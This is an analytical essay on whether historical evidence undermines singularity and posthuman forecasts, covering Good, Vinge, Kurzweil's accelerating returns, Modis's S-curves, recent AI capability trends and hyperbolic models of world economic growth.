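# Does History Undermine Forecasts of Posthuman and Machine-Intelligence Futures?

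## The forecasts and the kinds of historical objection

Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have forecast that technology will end the present human era, either because machines will exceed human intelligence or because people will use technology to remake themselves. Most forecasters cite history, usually a record of accelerating technical change, and their critics often cite history too. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have objected that the forecasters misdescribe how technologies developed or draw conclusions that no amount of history could support.

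A few terms recur throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A posthuman is a being that has passed beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds, and writers also use the word for the condition of such beings. Transhumanists hold that humans can and should use technology to overcome those limits. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical change becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before.

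### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live, as if it were heading for "some essential singularity" after which life in its familiar form would have to end. Later writers treat this sentence as a forecast, but it is a vague one, with no date, mechanism or mention of thinking machines. Ulam also does not make clear whether he or von Neumann proposed the idea. Just before this sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science altogether, which would be a very different future.

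Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good turned the suggestion into an argument. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods that produce AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural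 circuitry and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, compares the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole, where understanding fails. In a 2001 interview included in the same entry, Vinge said that von Neumann had been thinking of technical progress in general, while his own idea was specifically that technology would create something smarter than humans.

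Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium ten years after the *Omni* piece. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of December 2026 that period has not ended. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, Fisher and Severini (2025) find three mechanisms in Vinge's paper. The first is the acceleration of technology, for which Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The second is Good's intelligence explosion, which Vinge supported with an analogy. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and that faster minds would stand to us as we stand to other animals. The third is competition. Vinge argued that each advance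 in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first, and he concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

Vinge's forecast was conditional, and he also described how it might turn out wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, in which case the hardware of 1993 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might also be right that machines cannot think. In either case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement, and people would have very powerful computers that never "wake up".

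Vinge also thought that brain–computer interfaces or biology might raise human intelligence, and that this could prove easier than building superhuman machines. This idea overlaps with the transhumanist hope of a posthuman condition, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. But the prospect of such long lives made him uneasy, because a mind that stayed the same size would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might come to care little about the person it began as. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that much confusion comes from conflating the machine and enhancement scenarios, since writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as salvation. An objection to one may not apply to the other; historical evidence about computer chips, for instance, has little bearing on how far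 biology can extend human life.

### Determinism, social shaping and the bicycle

Many of the objections draw on an older dispute about whether technology drives history, the question in the title of Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a college reference page, divides this view into two claims, that technical development follows a predictable path that culture and politics cannot alter, and that the resulting technology then organises society. A person can accept either claim without the other. Social shaping is the rival view that interests, institutions and users determine which technologies people build and what those technologies do. Most historians lean toward this view. The MIT STS Program (1994), in its description of the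 essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who have studied the origins of technologies closely generally find that they are social products, open to democratic control.

The standard illustration is the bicycle. In the usual story, a series of improvements led from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the low "safety" bicycle that people still ride. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, call this linear account a "retrospective distortion". In the 1880s several quite different designs were serious rivals. Manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers that the usual story dismisses as oddities, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which it treats as the ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially. Different groups also wanted different things. Sporting young men liked the high wheel, but custom kept women off it.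 An advice column of 1885 told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church.

The air tyre shows how users settled a design. Dunlop meant it to reduce vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public found it comical, and the men who raced high-wheeled bicycles did not consider vibration a problem. When air tyres were fitted to a racing bicycle, spectators laughed until it outpaced every rival. Soon no serious racer would ride anything else. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure", the point at which the groups concerned regard a problem as solved. UMSL's *The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of university course notes, dates the end of the nineteen-year process to 1898,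 when everyone understood a bicycle to have low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

When forecasters draw a trend line through the winning designs, they leave out the alternatives that were still open at the time, which makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. But the air tyre really was faster, and once cyclists had chosen speed as the test, its performance decided the outcome. Pinch and Bijker rightly insist that nothing made speed the necessary test. Vinge in effect argues that competition does impose a test on intelligent machines, because rivals who fear falling behind will all apply the same one and keep whatever passes it. This kind of determinism works through society rather than independently of it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has defended a version of it, and the single example of the bicycle cannot refute it.

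### Two meanings of historicism

"Historicism" is a confusing term because it has two nearly opposite meanings. The philosopher Karl Popper used it for the belief, which he considered mistaken, that history obeys laws that allow us to predict its course. It can also mean the practice of explaining ideas by their historical setting, as intellectual historians do. Critics who accuse forecasters of historicism in Popper's sense are practising the second kind themselves when they trace the idea of the singularity to religious hopes of an end-time.

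An accusation of historicism can mislead, because a critic who makes it may not share Popper's objection. Fisher and Severini cite the systems theorist Graeme Snooks, who charges Kurzweil and others with unscientific historicism but then calls for a more dynamic model of human and cosmic development. He therefore objects that the forecasters have the wrong law of development, whereas Popper argued that no such law exists.

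### Five historical objections

Snooks is one of the critics who accept that past change follows a pattern but say that forecasters have misread it. Most of the long dispute over Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that technical progress as a whole grows exponentially, is of this type. So is the position of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who, as Eden reports, accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but sees no reason to think that superintelligence will matter more than earlier leaps in complexity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expected machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years. He denied only that runaway improvement would follow, partly because AI systems had so often shown large early gains followed by smaller ones. If a system of intelligence 1 gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on,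 it improves for ever but never passes 2. Good's argument therefore has a gap, since endless self-improvement does not by itself produce an explosion. Only evidence can settle whether the gains do shrink in this way.

Others point to the record of failed forecasts. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker on the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars that he read about as a child and that never arrived. Vinge was aware of this complaint and mentions a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

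A list of failed forecasts proves little unless someone also counts the successes, and the same forecaster can have both. Ulam recalls that von Neumann, who knew a great deal of history and projected it forward, guessed the political events leading to the Second World War with amazing accuracy, but then wrongly expected another calamity to follow almost at once. Good got his date wrong, but his guess about neural circuitry looks far better now that the leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

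The objection that society, not technique, decides outcomes generalises from cases like the bicycle and challenges claims of inevitability. Fisher and Severini add that belief in the forecast is itself one of the social causes. Companies and states that think AGI is inevitable race to build it first, and if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough of them believed it was. A forecast that comes true this way is still accurate, so the objection casts doubt only on the inference that nobody could have chosen otherwise.

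Another objection is that the ideas behind these forecasts have suspect origins. Critics have called the singularity a religious idea in technical language, the "rapture of the nerds", and others have traced transhumanism to eugenics. A belief's origin does not settle whether it is true, but it does matter when the belief is used as evidence. Fisher and Severini make this point about the expert surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on in 2014 for his dates for human-level machine intelligence. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey creators had run. If people at such meetings already shared the singularitarian outlook, their agreement adds little independent support.

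The most sweeping objection is that nobody can infer the distant future from the past. Popper gave the best-known philosophical version. Some economists take a milder view. Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. Vinge conceded part of the objection in advance. He claimed to foresee the singularity but almost nothing after it, because he thought the world after it would be unknowable. Anyone who accepts the objection in full has to give up some of the other historical objections. If the past is no guide to the future, a hundred failed forecasts are no evidence that the next will fail, and projecting an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, is as unfounded as projecting an exponential.

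### What "undermine" could mean

A critic can object to a forecast in four ways. The simplest is to show that it is false. A critic can seldom do this with history alone, unless the forecaster gave a date that has passed, as Good did, or claimed that something must happen. To refute a claim that something must happen, it is enough to show a real possibility that it won't.

Historical objections also differ in whether they remove support for a forecast or provide evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks a forecast is as likely as not to come true, then learns of a historical trend that would be three times as likely if the forecast were true as if it were false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. A critic who shows that the trend is worthless as evidence brings the probability back to 50 per cent. Lowering it further requires evidence against the forecast, such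 as a low base rate. If only one in ten comparable forecasts came true, the starting odds would be 1:9, and even with the trend intact the probability would be only 25 per cent. This result depends on the reference class, the set of past cases counted as comparable when calculating the base rate.

Finally, a critic may show that the question is badly posed. Walsh notes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale of measurement, because the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The question has no answer until someone chooses a scale. The forecast that machines will outperform people at most cognitive tasks doesn't have this problem, and a person can accept Searle's doubts about machine minds and still expect it to come true.

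How much a critic must show depends on how much the forecaster claimed. Fisher and Severini call those who think the transformation inevitable "strong" transformationalists and those who think it merely likely "weak" ones. Vinge is their model of a strong transformationalist. Bostrom took the weak position in a 2009 essay, where he held that a posthuman future requires present technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and that both are probable but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini add that anyone who expects AGI soon must assume exponential progress, but this claim is too broad. Walsh expected superhuman machines without runaway progress, so an argument against exponential growth would not have weakened his forecast.

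For each of the nine cases that follow, we identify which of the five objections the critics are making and which part of the forecast it applies to. We then assess whether the objection shows that part to be false, removes support for it, makes it less likely, or reveals a question that nobody had properly asked.

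## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the dispute over its curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious historical argument for the singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people mistakenly expect change to continue at its recent pace because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He held that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000. If progress runs at 2 times that rate in the first decade, 4 times in the second and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years.

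Kurzweil explains accelerating progress by arguing that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, and that technology continues biological evolution by faster means. In his account, any single method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. They then turn to a new method with its own S-curve, and the successive curves add up to exponential growth.

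Kurzweil's main evidence came from 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He plotted how many calculations per second each one provided per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over that time, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, therefore described only the fifth of these technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

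He also offered a simple model in which computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result is double exponential growth. Kurzweil used a curve of this kind to calculate that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

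These results depend on strict proportionality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a more general equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the level of technology. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires r to be exactly 1. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances, and if r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil thought it unlikely that A would reach infinity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which dA/dt is proportional to A log A, so that A grows double exponentially but is finite at every date.

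Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Walsh notes that 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, whereas 2ᵗ is always finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil explains that he meant the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see. But a smooth curve has no horizon marked on it, so the forecaster has to choose which level counts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his predictions that an AI would be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that people would have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines by 2045. The shape of the curve gives no reason to prefer 2045 to 2035.

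The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Bess has progress doubling in fourteen years, then in seven more, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would total 28 years, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles once a decade, the first twenty years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, takes about 12.5 years, and the next three equal amounts take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. Bess therefore refutes a more extreme law than the one Kurzweil stated in 2001.

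### Henry Adams and his dates

Almost a century earlier, Henry Adams had based a law of history on a doubling time. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers by starting with the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship and halving it for each decade back to 1835. The result was 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. If progress continued at this pace, he expected Americans alive in 2000 to have limitless power. He had no figures for the period before 1820 and assumed slower doubling times. He also saw that growth might slow, because if the mind grew like a vegetable, it would have to reach its limits.

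Adams calculated his date of 2025 from a theory of historical phases, though Fisher and Severini trace it to his coal figures. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would follow for about seventeen and a half years, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He got 2025 by extending the mechanical phase to 2000, which made it 400 years long and the next two phases 20 and about 4.5 years. The "straight line to infinity" was his description of the twentieth century as a whole. He did not claim to know what would come after the limit,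 but he mentioned a stationary period of indefinite length as one possibility.

The square root of a length of time depends on the unit, which is a worse problem for this rule than the passing of 1921. In months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, and the square root is 60 months, so the electric phase should have ended in 1905. In decades, it should have lasted until about 1955. Kurzweil's calculations about computers don't have this problem, because a doubling time of one year is the same length of time in any unit. His claim about the overall rate of progress is closer to Adams's, since it requires someone to decide what counts as one step.

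### Modis's S-curves

Kurzweil's most persistent opponent is Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who compiled much of the long-run data Kurzweil used. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, holds that exponential growth in any real process is the early part of an S-curve. He uses the logistic curve, in which the growth rate is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field, for instance, multiply faster as their numbers rise, then more slowly as they approach the number the field can support.

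Kurzweil accepts that growth within each paradigm levels off, but says that the next paradigm then takes over. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that a series of small S-curves can form a larger one, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italian railways spread in three waves. In both cases, the waves together formed a single S-curve. These examples show that such a series can end, but not when the one in computing will.

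Modis tried to estimate how much growth was left. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a proportion p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is about 15 per cent, and Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two curves after that. A process that still looks exponential must therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. For an upper limit, Modis assumes that a process at less than about 10 per cent of its final size cannot seriously affect society. From the histories of American oil, microchips and world population, he concludes that the remaining increase could be at most fourteenfold, which is too little for a singularity.

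The history of computing contradicts the added premise. In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil said that the price-performance of computers had improved several billion times since he was an undergraduate. By then engineers had already used computers in the first space launches, so computing affected society when its price-performance was less than a billionth of its later level. Modis could answer that each paradigm had its own ceiling, but then his limit would apply only to individual paradigms and not to the cascade.

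Kurzweil and Modis also drew different curves through the same milestones. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, extended his law back to the beginning of the universe, and one of its central charts used Modis's data. Modis had gathered 302 milestones and grouped them into 28, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed all 28 were equally important. The change each milestone introduces is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows, so milestones closer together imply faster change. An exponential fit put the next milestone in 2009 and predicted one every six days by 2022. A logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone by 2012, so he favoured the logistic fit.

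In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, which he had dated to 1995. The gap between the two was 28 years, whereas the exponential curve had implied 14 and the logistic 38. He has since fitted a new curve, which puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052 and the peak rate of change at about the present. The logistic curve in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), fitted to the earlier milestones, had put that peak around 1990, when it reached 50.1 per cent of its ceiling.

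The milestones are too weak as data to support either curve. Modis admits that only twelve of his original fifteen timelines were independent, that he supplied the dates for one of them himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. For the 2025 paper he took 25 milestones from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. The most serious doubt, which Modis also raises, is that people remember recent events better than remote ones. This alone would make milestones crowd towards the present, no matter when someone drew up the list. If he is right, the crowding is not evidence about 2045 or for his own S-curve.

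Modis also argues that society restrains runaway trends. American road deaths, for example, stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades after the mid-1920s, although the number of cars kept growing. His argument resembles social shaping but leaves very little room for human choice. He thinks someone else would have led the car-safety campaign of the 1960s if Ralph Nader had not, and he compares environmental campaigners to puppets of deeper forces. He is as much a determinist as Kurzweil and disagrees with him mainly about where the curve is going.

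### Early growth and unknown ceilings

Kurzweil and Modis both expect growth in computing to level off eventually. Kurzweil calculated from the physics of computation that computing could still improve by a factor of trillions, while Modis expected far less. We cannot tell from past growth who is right while the ceiling is far away. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, either exponentially or along a logistic curve whose growth slows as it nears its ceiling.

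| Type of growth | After 4 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.4 | 403 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 7.3 | 288 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 6.9 | 80 |

After four years the exponential is about 6 per cent above the lower S-curve, a difference that measurement errors could easily hide. After twelve years it is five times as high. Modis had the same difficulty with world population. When he fitted an S-curve to the figures for 1900 to 2009, the curve never rose above 10 billion people. When he fitted one to estimates covering the time of Christ to 2000, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, and he put the uncertainty at up to 75 per cent either way.

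In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Vinge said the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires and whether progress will reach that level. If the required level in the example is 50, the exponential passes it after 7.8 years, the higher S-curve after 7.9 and the lower one after 9.2, so the choice of curve hardly matters. But the lower S-curve never reaches a level of 200. Modis's objection defeats Kurzweil's claim of inevitability and removes the support that the trend seemed to give to a date in the 2040s. It would be a reason to think superhuman machines less likely only if Modis could show that the ceiling lies below the level they need, which he has not done.

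Modis's forecast of Internet use shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. He wrote that the share of Americans online had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent, and that the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent, though he allowed for another wave of growth after a pause of about a decade. Fisher and Severini report that use in the United States was around 92 per cent in early 2025 and still rising. Nobody doubted the curve's general shape, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent, but he still got the ceiling wrong. His forecast for AIDS was better. An S-curve he fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all American deaths, and the figures for the following decade matched it.

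Kurzweil dismissed the Internet example, saying that the number of people doing anything will obviously level off and that communication should be measured in bits, or bits per dollar. He also said that his law concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, so GDP, road deaths and population are irrelevant to it. His 2001 essay described a much broader law, one that "applies to all of technology". In that essay he also used the growing number of Internet hosts as an example of a predictable exponential, although a count of hosts, like a count of users, does not measure bits.

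Critics have long suspected Kurzweil of choosing evidence that suits him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he picked points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and asked whether anyone thought a calculator of 1901 could offer better value than a computer of 2001. This is a good answer about the choice of machines, but it leaves open the choice of what to measure. For instance, a commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* complains that his figures for solar power always show installed capacity and never watts per dollar. This complaint largely does not apply to the narrower law of 2012, which names its measures in advance. That law's weakness is that cheaper computation does not by itself bring the transformation of all human life that Kurzweil also predicted.

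### Three questions about the future of technology

Fisher and Severini see the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis as typical of a wider division. They call the opponents of the transformationalists "skeptics" and divide them, too, into strong and weak. Weak skeptics such as Modis think long-range forecasting is possible but Kurzweil has the wrong model. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, so they have as much reason to reject Modis's 2033 as Kurzweil's 2045.

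Fisher and Severini hold that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it, over what time span technological prediction makes sense, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. They say the available answers are "not liable to scientific proof" and depend on beliefs about history and technology.

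This seems right about inevitability, since no record of past growth can prove that growth will continue. But it is too strict for weaker claims, because scientists usually weigh evidence without expecting proof. Fisher and Severini themselves define AGI by its performance on tasks, which testers can compare with human performance. Such tests do not resolve Searle's doubts about machine minds, but most forecasts about AI's effects do not depend on resolving them. Researchers can also partly measure how far ahead prediction works by scoring old forecasts over different time spans, as they have done with Kurzweil's dated predictions.

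Fisher and Severini propose a model of innovation with two quantities. Bottlenecks hold back progress in everything that depends on solving them, and innovations are the new ideas that remove them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If they grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier to achieve, and the world heads for a singularity. Fisher and Severini give no unit for either quantity, so the model as it stands can't be used to tell which of these outcomes is under way.

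The equation dA/dt = kAʳ helps distinguish Fisher and Severini's three worlds. An r below 1 corresponds roughly to stagnation, an r of 1 to steady progress, and an r above 1 to progress toward a singularity. Researchers can estimate r from records of research effort and results, and economists have found research productivity falling in many fields. Fisher and Severini's caution is justified here, because an estimate for the past may not hold once AI systems do much of the research. But evidence can still make one world more or less likely, even if it never proves which one we live in.

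### Where the trends in AI stand

Walsh wrote in 2016 that progress in machine-learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, but in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can reach the same capability two years later with about one thirty-sixth of the computation.

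Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the computation involved. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the gains in algorithms may depend on a growing supply of it.

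This evidence fits Kurzweil's general idea better than his hardware charts do. He had told Modis that software was improving exponentially too, and cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Modis had expected a lull in the improvement of microchips and PC operating systems until about 2030. Even if he was right about chips, AI capability kept rising, and much of the growth came from algorithms. Kurzweil's account would lead us to expect this kind of substitution.

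The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

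These figures are evidence against the claim that AI progress has already levelled off. They cannot show that the growth is exponential, because that again depends on the choice of scale. They also cover little more than two years, and steady gains over that period are compatible with a ceiling just above the present record or far beyond it.

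## Forecasts of explosive economic growth drawn from long-run data

Kurzweil's curves mostly describe machines, but other forecasters start from gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world produces in a year. Researchers have estimated GWP back many thousands of years, and on these estimates the world economy has taken less and less time to double. The earliest doublings probably took millennia, while output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If doubling times keep shrinking, growth will become explosive within decades. These forecasters are the ones appealing to history, and they accuse those who expect steady growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year of looking only at the recent past.

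### An equation that reaches infinity

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reaches an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the researcher David Roodman interprets the choice of day as a joke. That date has now passed, but the curve had stopped fitting the data long before. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

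Later researchers applied the same equation to output:

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

Here Y is output, a is a constant, and the growth rate is aYᵇ. This has the same form as the earlier equation for technology, dA/dt = kAʳ, with r = 1 + b. Growth is exponential when b is 0 and faster than exponential when b is above 0.

Output becomes infinite on a definite date if b is above 0, but never if b is 0. When b is above 0, Y⁻ᵇ shrinks by the same amount, ab, every year under this equation, so it reaches zero after a finite time, and at that moment Y is infinite. This takes 1/(b × current growth rate) years. If b is 0.5 and growth is 3 per cent, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

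| Years from now | Growth rate, b = 0.5 | Output compared with today, b = 0.5 | Output compared with today, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6 times | 3.3 times |
| 50 | 12% | 16 times | 4.5 times |
| 60 | 30% | 100 times | 6 times |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 times | 7.2 times |

Someone living in the b = 0.5 economy would see little more than a long boom for the first forty years, because nearly all of the growth comes in the last few years.

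### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thought that a series of separate exponentials described history better than one smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), he used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred ancient output from ancient population.

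Hanson combined an old and a new part of the economy, x and y, with the formula (xᶜ + yᶜ)^(1/c). If c is 1, the two add up. A high c makes the switch from one to the other abrupt, and a c near 0 makes it very gradual. His best fit had three growth modes. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. Farming replaced hunting quickly (c = 2.4), but industry replaced farming so slowly (c = 0.094) that he dated the midpoint of the change to 2020. Because industry took over so slowly, his industrial doubling time is much shorter than the roughly 15 years he saw in the actual economy.

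Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next speeds up by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would begin, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last through as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. Using farming as the earlier mode gave 1976 and using hunting gave 1996, both of which had already passed. Using the growth of animal brains, which he treated as a still earlier mode, gave 2072. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a dramatic change was likely within a century if faster modes are possible. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes of doubling in days, but says that the data only "weakly" suggest this.

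The figure of two weeks depends heavily on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as the formula Hanson preferred, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also tested both formulas on the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Both formulas extrapolate from a handful of transitions, too few to show how much the next one might differ.

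### Roodman's model

Roodman returned to the single curve and gave it a proper statistical form. The data in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), start in 10,000 BC, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, and end in 2019. Over that period, world output rises from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. He added random shocks to the equation at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of his simulated histories and still has not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

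His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When the model starts from the economy of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This probability doesn't account for the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

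Some evidence suggests that Roodman's model is wrong. For each date, Roodman refitted the model to the earlier data and tested how well it predicted output at that date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was therefore more than an ordinary fluctuation around the trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

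This recent slowness makes a large difference to the date. Without the shocks, an economy with a b of 0.55 would have to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. The actual economy had grown by about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000, and starting from that rate, the same equation gives a date close to 2070. Extending Roodman's data from 2000 to 2019 also moved the median date from 2031 to 2047.

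The choice of data series matters even more. The model gives a median explosion date of 2175 when fitted to population alone, but its median path explodes by 6600 BC when fitted to output per person. Roodman had warned that the equation suits total output better than either series, because people invest output, not output per person, in further growth.

### What an infinite value means

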